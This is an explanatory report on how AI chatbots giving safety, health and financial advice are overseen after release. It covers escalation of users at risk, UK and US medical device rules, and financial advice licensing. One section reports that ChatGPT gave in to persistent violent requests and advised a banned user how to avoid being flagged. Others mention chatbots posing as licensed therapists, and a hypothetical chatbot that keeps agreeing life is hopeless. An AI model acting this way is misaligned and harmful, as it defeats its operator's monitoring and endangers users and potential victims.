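One reason to alert others is that a company may be the only one that knows a user is planning to kill someone, and the potential victims can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. Some people also tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts that they hide from their family. If nobody else finds out, a sympathetic reply and a phone number may be all the help they get.

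A company cannot know in advance which of its flagged users are dangerous. Mass violence is so rare that even careful reviewers would mostly refer people who would never have hurt anyone. Suicidal thoughts are much more common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Sending police to all of them would be impossible, and it would also be harmful, because an unexpected visit from armed officers can frighten or humiliate someone in crisis and sometimes ends in violence.

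Companies also have reasons to report too much. If they face penalties for missing a danger but none for a needless referral, they are safer referring more people. An opinion piece in the Epoch Times makes this kind of argument about Canada's bill, which would allow penalties of up to 3 percent of a company's global revenue. Schuler reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that OpenMedia, a digital-rights group, asked the parliamentary committee in November to build protection for users' rights into the safety plans that companies must submit.

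Users who expect a company to report them may stop confiding in its chatbot. They would then lose any help it gave them, and the company would miss warning signs. Therapy provides some evidence of this. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted duties to warn at different times, and estimated in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5 percent. Patients may have avoided treatment or hidden violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. Homicide rates change for many reasons, so this finding is far from conclusive, but it gives reason to doubt that a stricter duty always saves lives.

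There is little evidence on whether chatbot referrals lead people to get help. In support of its trusted contact feature, OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide. That is a good reason to try the feature, but the launch announcement came too early to include data on how many alerts led to a conversation with a friend, or whether those conversations helped.

A 2019 randomised trial by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested something close to the crisis-line step. Software on Koko, an online mental health service, identified posts by people in crisis and offered them referrals. Only about a fifth said they were very likely to use one, and common reasons for holding back included just wanting to chat. Some users also received a short automated exercise that addressed their reasons. Among those who answered a follow-up a few hours later, people given the exercise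 used crisis services 23 percent more than the others. Fewer than half answered, and the trial did not measure whether they were safer. Still, the results suggest that showing a phone number is often not enough, and that a chatbot could do better by asking what is stopping someone from calling.

For suicide risk, alerting a trusted contact avoids some of the privacy concerns because the user agrees to it in advance and is told before an alert may be sent. But the most isolated users may have nobody to name. For violence against others, the decision can't depend on the user's consent alone, because potential victims have interests too. A legislature could set the threshold for escalation, as California did for therapists, but Bill C-34 would leave the final decision to each company.

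### When a case is closed but the fault remains

Police had the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account soon after the shooting, but the public didn't learn what was in it until September. Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones magazine, reviewed large parts of the attacker's ChatGPT history. According to Vennavally-Rao's summary of Follman's report, ChatGPT sometimes refused violent requests but complied when the user persisted, and it had advised the user how to avoid being flagged again. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions. British Columbia's attorney general said the company also refused the province's request for the records.

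If the report is accurate, ChatGPT had at least two faults that could affect other users. It did not keep to its refusals, and it helped a banned user evade OpenAI's monitoring. A police referral would have fixed neither fault, because police investigate a person and aren't required to check whether a chatbot gives the same replies to someone else. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards, but outsiders can't tell whether it corrected these replies.

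Formal criteria for escalating incidents can miss such cases too. Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria and tried them on ten AI incidents. One was a public safety case that they labelled a failed escalation of a credible risk signal, and the criteria classified it as "discard". In their scheme this means only that the incident needs no international response, so a national regulator might still want to investigate, but it would have to hear about the incident first.

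California's annual reports will not fill this gap. Suppose a chatbot spends two weeks agreeing with a user that life is hopeless, then shows a crisis line when the user mentions suicide. The company would count one referral, just as it would if the chatbot had responded well throughout. Bill C-34 would do more, because users could flag a chatbot's harmful behaviour, and companies would have to report how they handled the flags and summarise their own research on such behaviour.

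A reviewer who decides whether to alert a user's trusted contact already assesses the conversation, and could also record which model produced the replies and whether those replies made things worse. The company could then search other conversations for the same fault and report it without naming the user.

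## How are health advice systems overseen after release?

A company that finds a fault in its chatbot's health advice usually doesn't have to tell a health regulator, but the maker of a medical device does. Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on its *intended purpose*, the use its maker describes in labels, instructions and advertising. Two products that give the same health advice can therefore be subject to very different rules.

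### One question, two products

Suppose a woman in Leeds comes home from a long flight with a swollen, painful calf. She describes it to an app whose maker advertises it for checking how urgently you need care. Assessing symptoms is a medical purpose, so the app is a medical device, and its maker has registered it with Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Another passenger with the same symptoms asks ChatGPT. Both are told they probably have a strained muscle and should rest. Both have a blood clot, which travels to the lungs a few days later and puts them in hospital.

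| | Symptom app | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for problems after release | The maker must have a surveillance plan and follow it | OpenAI decides |
| Learning of the injury | The maker must tell the MHRA within 10 days, or 15 if it had anticipated this kind of harm | No duty under device law |
| A rise in less serious errors | The maker must report a statistically significant increase | No duty under device law |
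| Correcting the fault | The maker must investigate and tell the MHRA what it is changing | OpenAI decides |

The duties in the middle column come from rules that took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. The rules cover incidents that lead "directly or indirectly" to serious harm, which can include harm from advice. They also cover incidents that might have led to serious harm, so near misses can count. Makers of higher-risk devices must submit regular safety reports that estimate how many people use the product, which helps the regulator calculate incident rates. Makers of devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, write a simpler report and provide it if the MHRA asks.

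OpenAI has none of these duties for ChatGPT because it says its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The number of people who use ChatGPT for those purposes doesn't determine whether the duties apply. A disclaimer doesn't always rule them out, since regulators also look at how a company promotes its product, and OpenAI promotes a feature built for health questions. Small differences in purpose can change whether a product counts as a medical device. The MHRA's guidance on voice software for clinics, summarised in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, treats some of these products as medical devices but excludes those that only transcribe and summarise a consultation, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review.

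Under device law, the first passenger's injury could still go unreported. The manufacturer's reporting deadline starts only when it learns of the injury, and the hospital may never ask which app she used. She or her doctor could report it through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which accepts reports about devices as well as medicines. The second passenger could submit a Yellow Card about ChatGPT, but no device manufacturer would have a legal duty to investigate it.

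### Reports and ordered studies in the United States

American device makers generally have 30 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death or serious injury that their product may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline falls to five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but doctors and patients can choose whether to report.

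Under these rules, a device can contribute to an injury through user error or inadequate labelling, so a company can't avoid reporting just because the patient misunderstood the device's advice. This suits advisory software well, because the volunteers in Bean and colleagues' study lost so much information in conversation. The duty to report malfunctions is a poorer fit, because a malfunction is a failure to perform as intended, and a chatbot that gives a poor answer to an unusual question may be working as its maker designed it.

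For some moderate- and high-risk devices, the FDA can also order a surveillance study under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. One ground is that the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The company has 30 days to submit a plan and must normally begin the study within 15 months. An order could require a company to follow patients who received its advice, which few companies do voluntarily. But by the time the study began, the model that prompted the order could have been replaced several times.

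### Software for doctors and software for patients

Both mechanisms apply only to devices, and in January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents that help companies work out whether their product is a device. The first concerns *clinical decision support*, meaning software that helps someone choose a test or treatment. In 2016 Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device. To be excluded, the software must, among other conditions, advise a health professional and let them independently review the basis for each recommendation. The January guidance gives makers of such tools more freedom, for instance by letting some tools recommend a single option when only one is clinically appropriate.

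Software that advises patients does not qualify for that exclusion, so device law could cover a model's recommendation when a patient reads it but not when a doctor reads the same one. The distinction is reasonable, because a patient usually can't tell whether the reasoning is sound. Still, a professional reader is an imperfect safeguard, since the physicians in Wu and colleagues' study often failed to use good suggestions from GPT-5.4.

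Under a long-standing policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on many low-risk patient-facing tools, including software that takes a checklist of common symptoms and suggests possible conditions and when to see a doctor. In Chicago, the passenger with the swollen calf could get her bad advice from an app that might legally be a device, but its maker would face no enforcement for failing to report her injury.

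The second January document concerns *general wellness* products, which encourage a healthy lifestyle and pose little risk. Under this policy, an app can offer help with managing stress but not treatment for an anxiety disorder. So a company can stay outside the device rules by describing its chatbot as support for well-being, even if many of its users are ill. Depressed users may not notice the difference in wording, and the chatbot may respond to them the same way however it is advertised.

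### Mental health chatbots

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. It had first met a year earlier to consider generative AI devices in general, as MedTech Dive notes. By the 2025 meeting, the FDA had not authorised any mental health device based on generative AI, so it asked the panel about a hypothetical one: a chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression and that would talk like a therapist. The panel then considered riskier versions, including one sold without a prescription, one that could make a diagnosis and one for children.

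Panel members worried that such a chatbot could miss signs of suicidal thinking, worsen symptoms or encourage dependence. They discussed when a human would need to step in and how to monitor the product after release. The committee only advises the FDA, and the meeting created no new duties. The discussion focused on products that a company would present as treatment, but many people in distress talk to general-purpose chatbots.

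The rules may push companies towards less regulated products. Woebot Health, which made one of the best-known therapy chatbots, shut down its app in 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reasons were the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Woebot relied largely on replies that people had written in advance, so it was much more predictable than ChatGPT. Health start-ups fail for many reasons, so one closure doesn't prove that regulation was to blame, but Woebot Health faced costs in seeking authorisation that makers of general chatbots did not.

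In Britain, the MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for the health service, have a joint project on digital mental health, funded by the Wellcome Trust. Their guidance from February 2025 explains when a mental health product counts as a device, based on its purpose and how much its software does. The project also covers adverse events, which are unusually hard to define in this field. If a man's depression deepens while he uses an app, the app may have made him worse, failed to help, or had nothing to do with it. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, about as many people got worse after talking to a chatbot about hobbies as after asking it for personal advice. Reporting every decline would therefore flood the regulator with cases the product hadn't caused, but a company that reported only dramatic events could miss a product that slowly made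 thousands of people worse.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the agency's page for the paper, it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes and does not consider whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the paper's ideas for monitoring after release may require such powers. Formal policy could be years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed only years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

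The paper proposes judging risk on two axes. One is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The other is what the software does, in four levels that Lenz lists. Here they are with hypothetical examples:

| Activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Explains what can make a calf swell |
| Action directing | Tells the user to go to hospital today |
| Action taking with supervision by a health professional | Prepares an order for a scan, which a doctor must approve |
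| Fully autonomous | Orders the scan without anyone's approval |

Lenz compares the two axes to an international standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. More autonomous software gets less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to hurt someone.

That reasoning works less well for advice to patients. A chatbot that tells a woman at home to rest her leg only directs an action, so it ranks below a system that prepares an order for a scan, even though a doctor checks the order and nobody checks the advice. Even a non-directive answer can be dangerous if it lists strains and cramps but leaves out blood clots. The second axis could still put a missed clot near the top for severity, but a framework for patient-facing software would also need to consider whether anyone qualified reads the output before the user acts.

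The FDA is also considering a pre-release assessment loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. According to MedTech Dive, the agency reasons that a generative AI device can have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. A company would first put the device through *benchmarking*, a fixed set of tests, and then confirm its performance with clinical evidence, for instance by running it on real patients' questions without showing anyone the answers.

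Assessment after release may matter more than assessment before it. The FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if companies monitored their products more closely afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has endorsed this approach in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to follow it in practice. Monitoring options include repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for a decline in performance.

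Repeated benchmarks would detect an update that made the device worse on familiar questions. But watching for a decline would miss a device that was too reassuring from the start, because its performance would not change.

Clinician review can find faults that were present at release, but it is slow. Suppose clinicians read 500 random conversations a month and find no harmful advice. By the rule of three, the company can be 95 percent confident after one month that the rate of harmful advice is below 3 in 500, or 1 in 167. A year of clean reviews lowers that limit to 1 in 2,000, but only if the model stays the same. If the company changes the model every three months, each version gets 1,500 reviews, and the limit for each is 1 in 500. Earlier reviews count fully toward a new version only if the company has good evidence that it behaves like the old one.

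None of these options involves asking patients what happened to them. The existing injury reports would still provide some of this information, but they have gaps.

### When the model under a device changes

Many companies build health products on a *foundation model*, a general model such as GPT-5.6 that another company develops and hosts. The FDA's paper would hold the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product. But the model's developer can change the model without asking the device maker, and users may not notice the change. If the developer adjusts its model to sound less alarming, a symptom app built on it might start telling people with blood clots to rest, even though the app's own code hasn't changed.

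According to Covington, the FDA wants comments on two kinds of protection, contracts and technical controls. A contract could require the model's developer to announce an update early enough for it to be tested. A technical control could keep the app on one version of the model, but only until the developer retires that version. The app's maker could also run the same test questions every day, which would help even if the developer forgot to give notice.

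Once a device maker knows about a change, it has to decide whether to ask the FDA for permission. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from recording the change in the company's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation before making it. A *predetermined change control plan* is an option between these two. The company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and once the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application.

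Such a plan suits changes that the device maker controls. A plan is much harder to write for a model that somebody else owns, because the device maker may not know what the next version will do. But requiring authorisation for every update could leave a known fault in the product while the FDA reviews the repair.

The FDA also suggested that developers of foundation models could voluntarily submit confidential information about their models in a *device master file*, which device makers could cite in their applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out that filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. A file could spare dozens of small companies from having to seek the same information from one large developer. But a developer that earns little from medical devices would have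 few reasons to submit one or keep it up to date.

### What the comments disagree about

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Patients, healthcare providers and device companies submitted comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the FDA to refine them and use them to decide how much evidence a product needs. It also insists that the term "device" should not cover software outside the legal definition. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents both device makers and developers of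 foundation models, whose interests probably conflict over whether developers must announce every change, since this requirement would benefit device makers but create work for developers.

Covington objects more to what the FDA left out of the paper: which generative AI functions are devices, how much monitoring each level of risk would require, and how the two axes relate to the three existing classes of device. Lenz adds that a company needs to define acceptable performance before it can test for it, and the paper does not explain how to define it for software whose answers vary.

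For general-purpose chatbots, what counts as a medical device matters far more than other oversight questions. If ChatGPT stayed outside the definition, even an excellent FDA monitoring scheme would not apply to most of the health advice people get from AI.

### Britain's National Commission

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. It published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. HTN reports that 73 percent of respondents to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65 percent wanted more done on surveillance after release. People who answer a call for evidence tend to have strong views, so these figures don't represent the public.

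MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the proposed *staged authorisation* to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new AI model would begin under close supervision and tight limits, and its maker would have to show that it worked safely in practice before getting fuller authorisation. HTN's account suggests that early use would be through healthcare providers able to manage the risks. Staged authorisation would need a different kind of supervisor for direct advice to the public, because a hospital can supervise a tool that its own staff use but not an app that people download and consult at home.

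The Commission also wants AI devices monitored for as long as they are in use, with regular performance reports and a way for manufacturers to report when a product is getting worse. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) quotes a recommendation for a mechanism that identifies each AI device in use, including its version. Investigators need the version to tell whether a fault is still there, but the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning could say only that he had probably used one of two versions of ChatGPT.

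The public would be able to search for safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents. The MHRA already publishes something similar for medicines. A search tool would help patients and journalists notice problems, especially if it gave the number of users as well as incidents.

The MHRA would also get stronger powers of enforcement. HTN mentions fines for manufacturers that break the rules, and a better Yellow Card scheme.

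Two recommendations about the boundaries of device law could affect advice more than any of these. Many makers of AI software place their own products in Class I, which lets them register without an outside assessment. The Commission found that this leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood, and suggested that some of these products may need more scrutiny before release. It also called for a clearer definition of a medical device, so that companies know when their software counts as one. The MHRA's announcement does not mention general-purpose chatbots, and whether the rules cover them would depend on how the government words that definition.

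The government accepted every recommendation on 6 October, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). This does not by itself change the law. Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, reports that the MHRA is due to publish draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a plan for carrying out all 44 recommendations by spring 2027. Meanwhile, the MHRA has opened the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test new approaches together. This phase will focus on surveillance after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

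Money and staff may matter as much as the wording. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a charity that supplied research to the Commission, said in the MHRA's announcement that the real test would be whether the health service had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

### Chatbots that claim to be doctors

American states license doctors and therapists, so they can regulate health chatbots without deciding whether they are medical devices. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI companies from using titles, letters or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The law covers both the chatbot's output and its advertising, and the state's professional licensing boards can enforce it.

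Two other states went further on mental health in 2025. Nevada prohibited companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental or behavioural healthcare. Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists there can still use AI for administrative work.

States can also use their ordinary consumer protection laws. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to AI characters. Paxton alleged that chatbots on these platforms could pose as licensed mental health professionals and invent qualifications.

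These measures address a danger, since a user who thinks a doctor is answering may be less likely to seek a second opinion. They do little to improve the advice itself. A chatbot could state clearly that it is not a doctor and comply fully with California's law, yet still tell the woman with the swollen calf to rest. The measures also don't require companies to count or report injuries. Lawsuits over bad medical advice can uncover some of that evidence, but only after someone has been hurt and can afford to sue.

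### Targeted monitoring or duties for everyone

The simplest way to close the gap would be to apply device rules to every chatbot that answers health questions. The volume of reports would not be the main obstacle. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users told the company each week about a serious injury after following its advice, OpenAI would file 3,000 reports a week, or about 156,000 a year. The FDA already receives more than two million device reports annually.

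Working out which injuries the advice caused would be much harder, because people who ask about their health are often already ill. If one in 1,000 of those users went into hospital in a given week for unrelated reasons, that would be 300,000 people, a hundred times as many as the injured group. If a cautious company reported every user who mentioned a hospital, the real cases would be hard to find among the unrelated ones. Full device rules could also lead companies to make their chatbots refuse health questions, which would harm people who can't easily see a doctor.

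Targeted monitoring would concentrate on questions where a wrong answer is most dangerous, such as whether a symptom is an emergency, how much of a medicine to take, or what to do about suicidal thoughts. Experts can agree on acceptable answers to many of these questions, and companies can test their systems on them after every update. Monitoring should cover these questions wherever users ask them. Most health conversations in OpenAI's trial took place outside its dedicated health feature, so a rule that covered only the feature would miss them. The Commission's proposal to regulate devices partly by function takes a similar approach, but it would help only if the definition of a device included general-purpose chatbots.

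However, any list of dangerous questions will be incomplete, and nobody would have put chloride substitutes on it. This is the best argument for adding one broad duty to the targeted ones. Companies above a certain size would have to report any serious injury they learn of if their advice, on any subject, may plausibly have contributed to it. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the bromide case no later than when Live Science asked it for comment.

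## How are financial advice systems overseen after release?

Financial regulators deal with bad advice by licensing advisers. Licensing covers harms that a duty to report serious injuries would miss, such as a pension that grows more slowly. A licensed firm has to check that its advice suits the customer, keep records, answer complaints and, in many cases, pay for losses it causes. Whether a company needs a licence depends on what its system recommends, whether the recommendation takes account of the customer's circumstances, and whether the company gives advice as a business.

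### What counts as regulated advice

Australian law separates facts from advice, and general advice from personal advice. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission explains the differences in *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), better known as RG 255. A company needs a licence to give recommendations or opinions intended to influence a decision about a financial product, but not to state facts that nobody could reasonably question, such as a fund's annual fee. Advice is *general* unless the company has considered the client's goals, finances or needs, or a reasonable person might expect it to have done so, in which case it is *personal*.

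A website that lists the features of various funds needs no licence. An app that recommends a few model portfolios without asking the user anything gives general advice. If the app asks about the user's finances and goals before it recommends a portfolio, it gives personal advice, and the company must act in the user's best interests. A company also needs no licence for advice that only divides money between broad types of asset. It could suggest putting 60 percent in shares, but it could not name the fund to buy.

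In Britain, regulated advice means a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. A company needs authorisation from the FCA to give such advice "by way of business". *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report commissioned by the FCA's board, explains that this means continuously and for commercial purposes. *Guidance*, which informs people or narrows their options without recommending a particular choice, usually falls outside the definition. In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, except publishers of impersonal advice such as newsletters.

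The FCA supervises firms that offer robo-advice but treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its supervision, even when both give a customer the same recommendation. Suppose a woman in the UK enters her income, savings and retirement plans into a robo-adviser, and it recommends a fund with 80 percent in shares. The firm behind it has made a personal recommendation and answers to the FCA. She could get the same recommendation by entering the same details into ChatGPT, but OpenAI sells a general subscription, doesn't present itself as an investment adviser and has no licence to be one.

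ChatGPT may meet part of the Australian test for personal advice, because a reasonable person might well expect it to have considered the details they just typed. Its replies are also written for one user, unlike a newsletter. OpenAI could more plausibly argue that it isn't in the business of giving financial advice, but that argument gets weaker as it adds features for managing money. Mills wants the FCA's lawyers to examine how the "by way of business" test applies to general-purpose chatbots.

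### What licensed firms have to check

Most of these duties assume an adviser with identifiable clients. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) describes financial regulation as built around a licensed adviser who owes the client a duty of care and carries insurance. The central requirement is *suitability*, meaning a recommendation must fit the customer's goals, finances and ability to bear losses.

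American robo-advisers usually register as investment advisers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They owe clients a fiduciary duty, which requires them to put the client's interests first. SEC rules also require written compliance policies, a yearly review of them, and accurate records, including every written agreement with a client.

Brokers follow a separate SEC rule, Regulation Best Interest. When a broker recommends an investment to an ordinary customer, it must have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in that customer's best interest. FINRA, the brokers' own regulator, requires firms to supervise their staff and review their communications with customers. Firms must report an allegation of theft or forgery to FINRA within 30 days. They must also send it statistics on written complaints every quarter, so it can spot a firm whose complaints are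 rising. Investment advisers don't have to send the SEC regular complaint figures.

Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It covers product design, price and value, customer understanding, and customer support. Firms must monitor the results for different groups of customers, and their boards must review the findings at least once a year. To help meet this requirement, a pension company could check whether people who followed its recommendations ended up paying higher charges.

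RG 255 deals most directly with software. ASIC expects a firm to document what its algorithm is for and how it works, test it before release and regularly afterwards, and keep records of changes for seven years. The firm must be able to suspend the advice if it finds an error likely to cost clients money or break the law. A suitably qualified person should also review a sample of the advice that clients received. If testing uncovers a breach or a likely loss, the firm may have to fix the algorithm, report the breach and compensate clients, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

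The firm must also turn some people away. If a tool does not cover mortgages, it should tell clients so, ask whether they want advice about repaying one, and withhold its investment advice from those who say yes. If a client gives inconsistent answers, the tool should point this out and let the client correct them, or the firm should contact or exclude the client. Most chatbots advise everyone who tries them, and ASIC says it is more likely to scrutinise a tool that does this.

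These expectations date from 2016, when robo-advisers mostly followed rules that people had written. A firm remains responsible for an algorithm that another company built, and ASIC expects it to understand the "rationale, risks and rules" behind the advice. A firm that builds an adviser on GPT-5.6 can record its own instructions and the model version, but it can't write down the rules that produced each answer or keep a copy of a model that OpenAI hosts. It is also harder to check the advice by sampling. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study that found chatbots' financial advice inconsistent, so a reviewer who reads one good answer learns little about what the next client will get.

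### How complaints lead to compensation

A British customer who loses money after bad advice first complains to the firm, which generally has eight weeks to reply. If the reply is late or unsatisfactory, the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman can order the firm to pay compensation, and the decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. If the firm has gone out of business, a separate compensation scheme may pay. Firms also report their complaint numbers to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and the ombudsman can alert the FCA to problems that affect many people.

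Australia has a similar system, in which licensed firms must handle complaints themselves and belong to an independent complaints scheme. Unless exempt, they must also carry insurance for compensation claims or have ASIC approve an alternative. The United States has no national ombudsman for investment advice. Customers of brokers usually take disputes to arbitration run by FINRA, while clients of investment advisers may have to use private arbitration or the courts, depending on their contract. The SEC can also fine a firm and distribute the money to the clients it harmed.

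Someone who follows bad advice from ChatGPT can complain to OpenAI, but the British ombudsman has no power over advice from an unauthorised company. Mills notes that general consumer law may provide a remedy in some cases. The user would probably have to prove what the chatbot said, that they relied on it, and how much better off they would have been without the advice.

In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 19 percent said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026). Pearl.com, which ran the survey, offers professional services and so has an interest in the result. People may also blame the advice when a sound investment falls with the market, or fail to notice that bad advice has lost them money.

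### Betterment's tax software

The American robo-adviser Betterment offered clients a free service called *tax-loss harvesting*. Its software scanned their accounts for investments that had fallen in value, sold them and bought similar ones. Clients kept much the same portfolio and could use the losses to reduce their tax bills.

The SEC's settlement order *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes several faults in the company's service. The averages in the last column are the estimated losses divided by the number of clients or accounts that lost out.

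| Fault | Dates | Clients or accounts that lost out | Lost tax benefits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned accounts every other day while advertising daily scans | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Did not disclose that combining two kinds of portfolio limited the service | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1 million | About $310 |
| Two coding errors switched the service off | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1 million | About $1,570 |

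Betterment learned of two coding errors through questions from a client and an outside investment adviser. The client's question, in June 2018, exposed an error that affected more than 600 joint trust accounts. The adviser's question, in January 2019, exposed an error that had stopped two databases from working together properly for at least 150 accounts. The same adviser asked why its clients were getting so few tax losses from the service, and Betterment credited those clients with about $9,000 but did not compensate others with the same problem.

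The order mentions no client who noticed the change in scanning, although it affected far more people. A client had almost no way to tell that the software had scanned their account on Tuesday instead of Monday. A client whose service was off, however, might have wondered why no emails came, since Betterment emailed clients whenever the software made a trade.

Betterment's own remedies were incomplete. It knew that the database error had lasted nearly three years, but told clients only that they might have missed opportunities in 2018, and credited some of them a total of about $28,600 for that year. It told no other clients about the joint trust error because it wrongly concluded that the error did no harm.

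The SEC objected that Betterment kept advertising daily scans after it began scanning less often, which may have been a reasonable way to cope with heavy trading. The SEC also objected that Betterment had no procedure for checking whether a code change made its statements untrue. Betterment adopted such a policy in July 2017, but the false statements continued for almost two more years. Until April 2021 it also lacked adequate procedures to make sure its engineers talked to the compliance staff who reviewed those statements. When investigators asked which clients had switched the service on, Betterment had no accurate records for March 2016 to October 2017.

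A regulator's inspection led to the case, according to the SEC (2023). In April 2023, more than seven years after the first coding error began, Betterment agreed to pay $9 million without admitting or denying the findings. The money went into a fund for affected clients and was more than twice their estimated losses. The company expected the median payment to be less than $100. Betterment also says the service has saved customers hundreds of millions of dollars in tax, so the faults made the service less valuable but still beneficial overall.

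The SEC could estimate the losses because Betterment, unlike a company whose chatbot only gives advice, managed the accounts and made the trades itself.

### Small losses shared by many people

Betterment's scanning change is a *correlated fault*, in which one error affects many people because they all rely on the same software. Separate human advisers are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

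Suppose an update leads a robo-adviser with 100,000 clients to recommend a fund that charges 0.5 percentage points a year more than an otherwise identical one. If each client invested $20,000, each would lose $100 in the first year, a total of $10 million. Few would notice, because ordinary market movements change the value of their investments by much more. If one client in 2,000 complained that year, the firm would get about one complaint a week.

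The loss also grows over time. At 5 percent a year, $20,000 becomes about $53,100 after 20 years. With the extra charge, it grows at roughly 4.5 percent and becomes about $48,200, which leaves each client about $4,800 worse off. The total loss is around $480 million. It builds up continuously, with no crash or missing payment to draw attention to it.

The sample reviews that ASIC expects would be much better than complaints at finding this fault. If the fault affected every client, a reviewer who compared the fund's charges with those of its rivals could find it in the first file. If it affected only 5 percent of clients, a random sample of 60 files would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected client. But the reviewer has to check costs, because a reviewer who checked only whether the fund's level of risk suited each client would approve every file.

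The firm would also need a tolerance based on the total loss, since a $100 loss may look too small to investigate. Existing limits on technical failures might not help, because Britain's impact tolerances and the EU's rules on financial IT incidents deal mainly with disrupted systems, and this robo-adviser is running normally.

Insurance may not cover the loss either. RG 255 warns that an insurer may treat all the losses from one flawed algorithm as a single claim. If the policy paid at most $2 million per claim, it would cover only a fifth of the first year's loss. If the insurer instead treated each client's loss as a separate claim, and the firm had to pay the first $5,000 of each, the insurer would owe nothing.

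If the recommendation came from a general-purpose chatbot, the 100,000 people might buy the fund through dozens of different brokers. Each broker would see customers apparently making their own choices and would have no advice on file to review. The chatbot company would have records of the advice but not of the purchases. Mills warns of a related problem among licensed firms: if many of them use the same model, a fault in it could affect them all at once, and regulators may have little idea how many firms depend on it.

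### Regulators' responses to generative AI

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule about conflicts of interest in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. Swan and Appelman (2025) explain in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* that it would have required brokers and investment advisers to evaluate such conflicts and to eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. An app that steered people towards frequent trading because the firm earned more from it might have broken the rule. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that any future attempt would require a new proposal.

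The withdrawal of the proposed rule left the older duties in place. Misra (2026) reports in *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face* that regulators are stressing advisory firms' existing fiduciary and disclosure obligations. The proposed rule would not have covered ChatGPT anyway, because it applied only to brokers and investment advisers.

FINRA told brokers in June 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Its oversight report of December 2025 suggested that firms have people check a model's outputs, store the questions and answers, and record which version of the model they used and when. These records would let a firm trace bad advice to a particular update and find the other customers who received it.

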